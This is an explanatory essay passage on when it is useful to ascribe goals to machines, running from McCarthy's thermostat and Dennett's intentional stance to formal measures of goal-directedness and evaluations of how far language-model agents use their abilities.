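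McCarthy meant the thermostat example partly as a provocation, and he granted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a simple thermostat. Ascribing beliefs and a goal is more helpful for thermostats in general, because the same description fits one that contains a bending metal strip and one that contains an electronic sensor.

Ascribing beliefs and goals can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. A plumber would check a different part of the system for each explanation.

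Ascribing beliefs to a program is harder to justify when we have its complete text, because in principle we could simulate it to find out what it will do. McCarthy gives several reasons to ascribe them anyway. We usually can't observe the program's exact state, and a simulation may be a billion times too slow. No finite number of simulations yields a general statement about how the program behaves. The beliefs and goals we ascribe are also likely to resemble what its designer had in mind, which helps us find faults. For example, if a shared computer won't run a man's program, it may "believe" that he has used up his quota, and a technician can check this with little knowledge of the code.

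### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, the player traces the electricity through the machine until it prints a move. This would take impractically long, but only this stance can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, she follows the program's instructions to work out which move they produce. She doesn't need to know what the machine is made of, but her prediction holds only if the machine works as designed.

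From the intentional stance, she asks what the best move would be, given the program's goals, the rules, and its information about the position. If she has left her queen where a bishop can safely take it, she predicts that the bishop will take it. She can do this in a second without reading the program's code. The prediction assumes that the program is in working order and good at chess, so it fails if the program plays badly.

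Dennett expects this strategy to be useful under two conditions. We must have reason to think the system is well designed for its goals, and we must doubt that we could practically predict it from either of the other stances. Natural selection gives us such a reason for animals, and the programmers' success gives us one for chess programs. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 also met the second condition, because they were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

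Dennett regards the choice of stance as pragmatic. A chess computer's opponent may refuse the intentional stance and "accept its checkmates", while a repairman may prefer the physical stance. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This definition leaves open whether the system really has any.

### What the light switch adds

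Yoav Shoham's light switch, described as a cooperative agent, fails Dennett's second condition because the rule "up is on, down is off" gives the same predictions with less thought.

Describing the switch as a helper who wants to please us also leads us to expect things that don't happen. Such a helper would respond if we called from the hall, or turn the light off if we had obviously forgotten it. To make the description fit, we would have to add that the switch learns our wishes only from its lever and never doubts what it learns. The description would then contain the mechanical rule, plus a claim about wanting that doesn't help explain or predict what the switch does.

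A small calculation, which is in neither McCarthy nor Dennett, gives the general condition. Let a_G be the share of predictions that come out right when an observer uses the goal, and c_G the effort each prediction takes. Let a_M and c_M be the same quantities for the best mechanical account she can use. If a right prediction is worth v to her, the goal serves her better when

v × a_G − c_G > v × a_M − c_M

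or, rearranged, when

v × (a_G − a_M) > c_G − c_M

So ascribing goals must predict behaviour more accurately or with less effort, and any gain in one must outweigh any loss in the other. It must also be better than making no prediction. Ascribing goals to the switch fails this test because it is just as accurate as the other account but takes more effort.

Suppose a correct prediction of a chess move scores 10 points, and each unit of effort subtracts 1. Working through the program by hand is always right but takes 1,000 units, so it scores −990. Ascribing goals to the program is right 40% of the time and takes 1 unit, so it scores 3 on average. But if the player has a copy of the program on her laptop, running it might also take 1 unit and would always be right, so it would score 9. Ascribing goals would then be the worse way to predict the next move, although it may still be the better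 way to explain the move or to predict the program's style next week.

Similarly, if the developers of the inbox assistant run it a hundred times on the same mail, they will probably predict its next draft better than anyone who reasons from its goals. But they need a goal, or some other general description, to predict its drafts for mail they haven't tried.

### Real patterns

This condition depends on how much effort the observer can make, but Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that the pattern she has found by ascribing a goal can still be real, and not exist only for her. His example is a set of pictures made of 900 black or white dots, with alternating bars in which random errors have changed some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each. A description such as "Ten black, ten white, and so on, except dots 57, 88 …" can be much shorter. For Dennett, a pattern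 is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so a picture with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits for the exceptions and a few more for the rule. If a share q of the dots is wrong, the shortest description of the errors takes on average about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

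bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, this is about 730 bits, which still saves something. With half of them wrong it is 900, and the pattern has gone.

The same reasoning applies to a chess program's moves. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. Specifying which of 30 legal moves was played takes about 4.9 bits, but only about 1.6 if the stance correctly narrows them to three. Ascribing the goal of winning therefore shortens the record of a long game considerably, even though it seldom singles out one move.

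Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one simple rule, to show how much work ascribing goals can save. In principle, a pattern of about ten trillion cells could form a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. She could instead work out White's best move and predict that White will play it, and she would be right most of the time if the program plays well.

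Two observers may find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on a simple rule and allows for many errors, and Brown, who bets on a more complicated rule that makes fewer errors. If both make money, Dennett sees no need to decide which has the true pattern. In the same way, the owner may predict her assistant's behaviour by ascribing to it a wish to save her time, while a developer may predict it from a tendency to accept polite proposals.

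McCarthy thought rival ascriptions of this kind were less likely. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. A single draft is like a very short cryptogram, so it can support more than one ascription. The owner would learn more if her calendar were already full on Friday. An assistant that aimed to save her time should check the calendar and suggest another day, while one that merely tended to accept proposals would accept.

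### The objection that anything has a goal

When two ascriptions explain what a thing does equally well, McCarthy prefers the one with fewer beliefs. This rules out saying that a stone has the goal of staying where it is merely because it can be described that way, because a stone that never changes or does anything is ascribed no beliefs at all.

A critic could say that everything has the goal of doing exactly what it does. This description is never wrong, but it is short only because it leaves out the behaviour, and stating the goal in full would take as long as describing the behaviour itself. Dennett makes a similar point about his dot pictures. Someone could name each picture with a letter and send only the letter, but a system of names that covered every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures themselves.

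The critic could also rely on a contrived interpretation, pairing each successive state of a stone's molecules with a position from a famous chess game and claiming that the stone is playing chess. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, requiring that a short program be able to compute the interpretation. The stone would fail because the critic's pairing is an arbitrary list that grows with the game. A short piece of code can usually turn the contents of a real chess program's memory into a board position. Researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on ideas like Dennett's.

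People can also defend a bad ascription of a goal by ascribing strange beliefs to the system. If a chess program loses its queen, it may have wanted to keep the queen but missed the threat, or it may have wanted to lose it. Dennett accepts that we can only ascribe beliefs and desires together. For living things, he narrows the options by assuming that they are well designed to survive. For a chess program, the obvious way to narrow them is to assume that it has the goal its makers built it to pursue, but this can mislead because a network can learn the wrong goal in training.

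These replies exclude the stone and the critic's inventions, but a thermostat still counts as having a goal under some conditions. Anyone who wants a stricter meaning of "goal" needs another requirement.

### Block's look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block held that such a machine would have no intelligence, however well it conversed.

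A chess-playing lookup table would store one reply to every sequence of moves by its opponent. If its makers copied the replies from a good program that searches ahead, the table would play the same games as that program. The intentional stance would predict the moves of both equally well, even though the table never compares moves or looks ahead.

The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. If the opponent always has 30 legal moves, her first twenty moves can form 30²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A real machine that keeps playing well in positions nobody prepared must therefore be working something out. This is a good reason to draw conclusions about real machines from their behaviour, but it doesn't answer Block, who only needs the table to be conceivable in order to show that good behaviour and intelligence are different things.

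McCarthy has a better answer, because he preferred to define mental qualities by a machine's internal state. He points out that a mental quality may never show in behaviour, as when someone thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so. He also wanted the beliefs we ascribe to a machine to account for changes inside it. When a searching chess program finds a threat to its queen, some of its stored numbers change, and we can call the result a belief that the queen is in danger. In the table, only the current position in the list changes.

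The editing test for stored goals shows the same difference, since only the searching program stores anything like the goal of winning. A programmer can make that program play to lose by reversing the scores it gives to positions, but she would have to replace entries throughout the table to make it do the same.

### Whether a useful ascription is true

A critic may think that ascribing goals to programs is useful but false, like assuming that the sun circles the earth when navigating a ship.

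Dennett's *True Believers* describes a disagreement between two views of belief in people. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that outsiders can only make educated guesses about. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which raises the worry that whether someone has a belief depends only on who is judging.

Dennett tests this worry with imaginary Martians, in a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes. The Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the Dow Jones average days ahead by tracking particles, without thinking of brokers as wanting anything. Dennett replies that they would still be missing something. They could predict that a broker will telephone an order, but they would have no simple way to express that an email would have served her just as well. The pattern that connects the call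 and the email exists whether or not the Martians need it for their predictions.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that Dennett's definition of an intentional system leaves too much to the interpreter. For Dennett, any system that we can usefully and extensively predict from the intentional stance is an intentional system by definition. List instead treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency, and as strong evidence if we cannot explain the system without the stance. He compares this to physics, where the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

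This lets List deal with Block's table more easily than Dennett can. List defines an agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a target or ranks outcomes. The table would lack such states and so would not be an agent, even if everyone found it useful to treat it as one. Its good play would be misleading evidence of agency.

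List answers the claim that an AI system is "really" only a mechanism by pointing out that a human being is also a biophysical system. Describing a person's neurons doesn't make it wrong to explain her vote by her preferences. He also asks whether a goal makes a difference to an action, which means that the system would not act that way without the goal and would still act that way in similar circumstances with it. Researchers can check this in software by editing the program.

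The comparison with gravity is weaker than it looks. Physicists accept gravity partly because no rival explanation does as well. But a program's code and data always predict its behaviour perfectly, and we turn to goals largely because that explanation is too long for us to use. List can answer, as Dennett does with the Martians, that the long explanation misses what many different internal states have in common. This supports the claim that there is a real pattern in the program's behaviour, but it is less clear that it supports the claim that a state inside the program represents the goal. To establish that, we would still want to examine its internal states.

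List and Dennett also disagree about chess programs. List declines to treat a chess computer as a choosing agent because one can describe it as a rule that maps each position to exactly one next position. He draws the same conclusion about thermostats. A thermostat's mechanical rule is easy to state and use, but nobody can write down the rule for a strong chess program without including the scores and the search that led people to talk of goals. List concedes in a note that a rule that includes these may not have eliminated choice. He also allows that a system counts as an agent if its complexity makes other explanations infeasible in practice, and Dennett thought chess computers had reached that point by 1971.

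### Agency in degrees

Much of this disagreement comes from asking for a yes or a no. McCarthy (1983) warned that if we put most human qualities into the definition of a mind, we will conclude that machines have none and learn nothing more about them. He recommended considering each quality separately. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does this for agency, with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: at a minimum, the system seeks certain states in many different situations and maintains them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it chooses actions by the value of their expected outcomes, as a model-based learner does.
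- Autonomy: it starts its own activity, and at a higher level relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without needing somebody else to carry out its outputs.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, and has learned that some steps are valuable because of what they make possible later.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. For Dung, it is enough that the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them.

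Dung follows Dennett in holding that a system is minimally goal-directed if ascribing a goal to it helps to predict, understand or control it. He adds that the pattern this ascription picks out doesn't depend on an interpreter. He also considers goal-directedness a basic dimension of agency, so a system that lacks it is not an agent.

Dung's examples include a pocket calculator, a chess system and a chatbot, but not a language-model agent. The table applies his criteria to the inbox assistant and completes the other two profiles.

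| Dimension | Calculator | Chess program that searches ahead | Inbox assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None | Higher level | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | None | Little or none | Minimal, because of its timer |
| Efficacy | None | Low, on a virtual board | Low, since it changes files but its owner sends the mail |
| Planning | None | Some, but only if it learned | Some, if its training included tasks with several steps |
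| Intentionality | None | None | Unclear |

The calculator resembles the light switch. We could predict that it will answer 56 to 7 × 8 because it wants to be right, but we can predict this just as quickly from the fact that it multiplies. It also has no state that it tries to reach or keep, and it does nothing to correct a wrong key press. Ascribing a goal to the chess program, such as capturing the queen, does help to predict its moves. The program also seems to meet Dung's higher standard, because it compares the positions that its moves lead to.

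Dung's rule that planning requires learning gives an odd result. A chess program written entirely by hand does not plan in his sense, even if it looks twenty moves ahead. Another program with the same search and a learned way of scoring positions would qualify, even if it chose the same moves. Dung requires learning because it makes behaviour flexible, but these two programs are equally flexible when playing chess.

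The inbox assistant differs most from an ordinary chatbot in autonomy and efficacy. Dung argues that ChatGPT is not autonomous, since it acts only after someone prompts it. Adding a timer and a mail tool changes this without changing the model, so the profile belongs to the whole assistant, including its harness. List considers prompting less important. He compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant, and judges the system by what it does while active.

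Dung counts one system as having more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. The chess program and the assistant both have more agency than the calculator. It may be impossible to rank those two against each other, because the assistant is more autonomous but may not calculate the value of outcomes as the chess program does.

Intentionality is the hardest dimension on which to judge the assistant. The assistant can write a paragraph in which it weighs the reasons for accepting Friday and decides to accept. To test whether those reasons affected what it did next, someone could edit the paragraph so that it ends with a decision to decline, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still drafts the acceptance.

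## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A developer needs a number to tell whether a new model pursues goals more consistently than the last one, and Dung's five dimensions do not provide one. Since 2018, several research groups have proposed ways to calculate such a number. Most start from Dennett's intentional stance and try to measure how much ascribing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior.

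### Agents, devices and a rock in a pipe

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same record of behaviour. A "device" explanation is a table of inputs and outputs, such as "turn left when there is a wall ahead". An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. Each explanation gives the observed actions some probability. Let M_g be the average of these probabilities over all the agent explanations, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let M_d be the same average over the device explanations. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

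P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

If M_g is 0.03 and M_d is 0.01, for instance, the system is an agent with probability 0.75.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which are its possible goals. A device in this grid picks each move from a table, based only on its last move and what is in the next square. More than 10¹⁴ different tables are still possible. A triangle that follows the walls looks like a device. One that takes the shortest way round several obstacles to the red balloon looks more like an agent, because a table would often have to give different moves for the same last move and next square. The method also allows for a triangle that changes its goal on the way, if it does so rarely.

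The answer depends on which explanations the observer includes. If the device explanations covered every possible program, some of those programs would contain a goal and a planner, so describing an agent as a device would need only a slightly longer description than describing it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run.

The method is also limited because it considers only what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so does exactly what something would do if it aimed to stop the water. The paper's own criterion is that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its price if it learned that its customers cared less about price, but the rock would stay as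 it is if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. Suppose an experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. If the mouse learns of the change and starts trying to go left, it is an agent by this criterion.

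A thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone connects it to a cooler instead of a heater, it will keep switching the machine on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat trained networks similarly. Training in a different environment would have produced a different network, but the finished network, with its weights fixed, generally will not adapt.

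Language-model agents are harder to classify because they can respond to news of a change even though their weights stay the same. Suppose the owner of the inbox assistant adds a note to its instructions that her mail program now sends every draft immediately. If the assistant then stops drafting acceptances, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do, but if it keeps drafting them, it is behaving more like the thermostat.

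### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' criterion gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that comes in degrees, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. On their definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that one can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. The calculation has four steps:

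1. Choose the decision to be explained, the outcome it may be aimed at, and a utility function that ranks the possible outcomes.
2. For every average utility that a system could achieve, from the worst to the best, find the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is the usual measure of randomness. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
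3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual decisions, scoring each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the system did.
4. Subtract the score that pure guessing would get.

In symbols, if π is the system's actual policy and U the utility function, then

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | I_D) − log (1/n_D) ) ]

Here π* ranges over the policies from step 2, and D ranges over the system's decisions. I_D is the information available at decision D, and n_D is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

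MacDermott and colleagues work this out for a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The policy that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives each direction a probability of one half and scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has a goal-directedness of 0.

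For a single decision, the policies in step 2 choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β represents how reliably the system picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large, the system almost always picks the best option. For the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, β is log 2. Doubling all the utilities would halve the best β but leave the predictions and the score unchanged, so the arbitrary choice of units for utility doesn't affect the score.

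A system can be perfectly predictable and still get a score of 0. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time, but assuming that it wants cheese does not help predict where it will go.

The highest possible score is the sum of log n_D over all the decisions, so it grows with the size of the task. A task with ten choices between four options each has a maximum of 10 × log 4, or about 13.9. A score of 2 would be impossible for the mouse but low for this longer task. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal and not acting at random, and a longer task gives more chances to collect that evidence.

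Often nobody knows which utility function to test. For example, a researcher might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In that case, the measure is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that this version of the measure cannot always separate means from ends. If a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. For example, if the inbox assistant can get the colleague an answer only by saving a draft, its score for the goal of saving a draft will be at least as high as its score for the goal of getting the colleague an answer.

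### Scores in a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows by 10 columns. A program starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff, which runs along the top row. Its reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind blows it one square further up than its move would take it.

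One experiment tested policies that made a random move with probability ε and the best move otherwise. The score for the real reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.2 at ε = 0.5 and almost 0 at ε = 0.9. A search for the utility function with the highest score gave 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 at the same values of ε. The scores fell because the more random a policy is, the harder it is to predict from any goal.

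The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising for a policy that is right at least nine times out of ten. It may come from how the measure models mistakes. The policies in step 2 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the tested policies made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A utility function that penalized the cliff less would have predicted those mistakes better.

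In another experiment, the policies were always optimal, but the researchers made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the real reward | Highest score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward was much lower with a larger goal, though it rose slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming at it. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real reward does. In the top row, the search found a lower score than the real reward gives. The search used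 a neural network that might not find the best utility function, so its results are lower limits.

### What the score depends on

The score depends on which outcome the researchers ask about. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 when they test for a goal about cheese, but 0.69 when they test for a goal about its own position, because wanting to be on the left predicts every move. A low score may therefore mean only that the researchers asked about the wrong outcome.

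Some choices of outcome also make every score high. Any system whose inputs fully determine its actions is maximally goal-directed towards those actions, because one can always construct a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. A broken program that replies "the the the" to everything would get the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards printing that text. For the inbox assistant, one would have to measure goal-directedness towards an effect of its text, such as the colleague getting an answer.

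Systematically avoiding a goal earns the same score as pursuing it. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese gets 0.69, and one that moves towards it only 20% of the time gets 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by pointing out that such regular failure is unlikely to be an accident. They also suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. Without this correction, a researcher who reads only the score could report that a mouse that always avoids cheese is highly directed towards it.

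The score also covers only the situations in which the researchers observed the system. The CoinRun networks would presumably have scored well for the goal of reaching the coin in their training levels, and worse once Langosco and colleagues moved it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring a system under deliberate changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, may separate real goals from spurious ones. Even without such changes, their own method requires running various policies in the system's environment, so researchers cannot apply it to a record of past behaviour alone.

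### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system may do badly at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

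GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Averaged over many attempts, random choices would give a height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model actually manages 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A weak model that does its best can score 1, and a model that does worse than random gets a negative score.

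The table applies both formulas to MacDermott's mouse, using the same utilities as before. All the values are new calculations except 0.19, 0.69 and the score for random movement.

| How the mouse moves | MacDermott and colleagues' measure | Everitt and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Towards it 80% of the time, but could do so always | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Towards it 80% of the time, which is the best it can do | 0.19 | 1 |
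| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | −1 |

To find out what a model could do with full use of its abilities, Everitt and colleagues divided each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which the model did every part as well as it had alone. There were four tasks with three to five blocks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks. The measurements are noisy, but the model can repeat them as often as it likes.
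- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build the two towers, although 20% of the actions change to random ones and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears 20% of the time.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

Repeating the measurements helps because the typical error is 10% of a block's height. If two blocks are 8 cm and 9 cm tall, a model that measures each once will put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. If it measures each four times and averages the results, it will get the order wrong about 5% of the time.

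In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and ran each one 30 times on every task and part. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but took no more and built a tower that was not the best possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Their shortfalls on the two tasks that required measuring were small enough that they could be due to chance.

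The results also show that a model can have an ability without fully using it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their scores for the whole task were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

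To check whether the models simply did worse as the conversation grew longer, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The results were generally better than when the models did the whole task by themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and suggesting that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model did not do as well as its abilities allowed.

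A model that measures each block only once may be directed towards another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A person who stops measuring to save time still has a goal, but their score covers only the goal in the prompt. A poor result could also mean that a model is bad at combining tasks it can do separately, although the transcripts nearly always showed the right general approach. In three of the tasks, though, the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

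The test may not distinguish well between stronger models, since the best two already scored near the top of the scale. It also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies.

Arghal and colleagues (2026) probed the internal signals of a language-model agent in a grid, using OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected the grid, so it was not relying on a preference for, say, the upper right. It also reliably collected a key when it needed one to open a door. But when there was no door to make the key useful, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not fully suppress that association in favour of the goal in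 its instructions.

To test whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its own picture of the grid, the researchers also worked out the best moves on the rough map that their probes had recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map. This suggests that many errors came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these matches must be coincidences, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Editing the agent's signals mostly failed to change its moves unless the researchers edited all the layers at once, so it is uncertain whether the agent was using the map they found.

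A goal-directed system also has to keep its goal over time. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. All the agents drifted from their goal to some degree. The best, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift increased along with the models' tendency to continue patterns in their growing record of past text. An agent that has done the same thing fifty times may do it again because that is the likely continuation of the record, even if its goal now requires something else.

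### A classifier for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to recognise goal-directed systems by how they could have arisen. One can produce a policy by picking actions at random, or by inventing a random reward and finding a policy that earns nearly the most of it. The reward can also be sparse, meaning that only a few situations bring any, so a good policy has to look further ahead. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π₀ as a ratio, for example

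G(π₀) = P(π₀ | sparse reward) / P(π₀ | any random reward)

A classifier estimates this ratio after training on examples of both kinds. If the two kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a policy a 0.8 probability of having come from a sparse reward, G is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Xu and Rivera first trained classifiers to distinguish policies made to earn a reward from random ones in 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten situations and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same situation. Policies the classifiers rated as goal-directed did this less often and kept more situations within reach.

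They then adapted the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on maths problems in the usual way, correcting the model's prediction of every token. For other copies, they corrected only one random token in each text, to imitate sparse reward. A classifier learned to use the copies' internal signals to tell the two groups apart. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens per text between the other two groups.

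The classifier detected a difference in training, but it is doubtful that the difference was in goal-directedness. In the small worlds, a sparse reward favours policies that take several steps towards a distant result. Correcting only one random token in a text also makes feedback sparse, but predicting that token requires no more foresight than predicting any other. A convincing test would show that the classifier's score predicts something else that goal-directed systems do, such as finding another route when the usual one is blocked.

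### Whether any such measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that all of these efforts share a mistake. They think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a researcher's formal model fits a system. They use variations on the mouse to argue against MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

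In the simplest variation, the grid has no cheese, so nothing the mouse does affects its utility. All policies then achieve the same average utility, and the most random of them is pure guessing. Because this is no improvement on guessing, a mouse wandering at random scores 0 on the measure. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude instead that this mouse counts as pursuing cheese, since every strategy is as good as every other. They concede the score in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in such a grid, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that none of it is goal-directed. The same calculation gives a score of 0 when they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

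A hungry mouse that searches every corner of a grid with no cheese is still looking for cheese, like Taylor's woman with her missing keys, but it scores 0. The measure is too strict in this case, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is too permissive. Researchers could address this by also testing the mouse in grids that contain cheese, or by measuring how goal-directed it is toward an outcome it can affect, such as the number of squares it has inspected.

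A more serious difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that reaches the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation tested, they get the same score. A new test can often separate them. If someone puts a different piece of cheese closer to the mouse and the mouse goes to that one, "any cheese" predicts its behaviour better than "this piece". But one can always describe the goal more finely than the existing tests can distinguish, so a score supports a goal only against the alternatives somebody has tried.

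In the last variation, two mice can see each other's moves. If they compete for the cheese and one moves away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has lost the scent. The causal diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use cannot contain loops, so they cannot represent two decisions that each depend on the other. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a real obstacle to measuring agents that deal with people and other agents all day, but a calculation can be hard and still have an objective answer. A researcher who wants to score only one mouse can also treat the other's policy as part of the environment, like the ice or the wind. The result then holds for that opponent but may not hold for a cleverer one.

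The argument does establish that a score depends on the goal, outcomes and situations the researcher has chosen. But researchers who make the same choices will get the same score, just as everyone who measures a car's speed against the road gets the same answer, so the score isn't a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger case if they mean that there is no single quantity to measure. The mouse that always avoids cheese gets the highest score on one measure and a negative score on another, and both scores are calculated correctly.

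Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside a system. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse searching for cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting artificial data points into two classes. They then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

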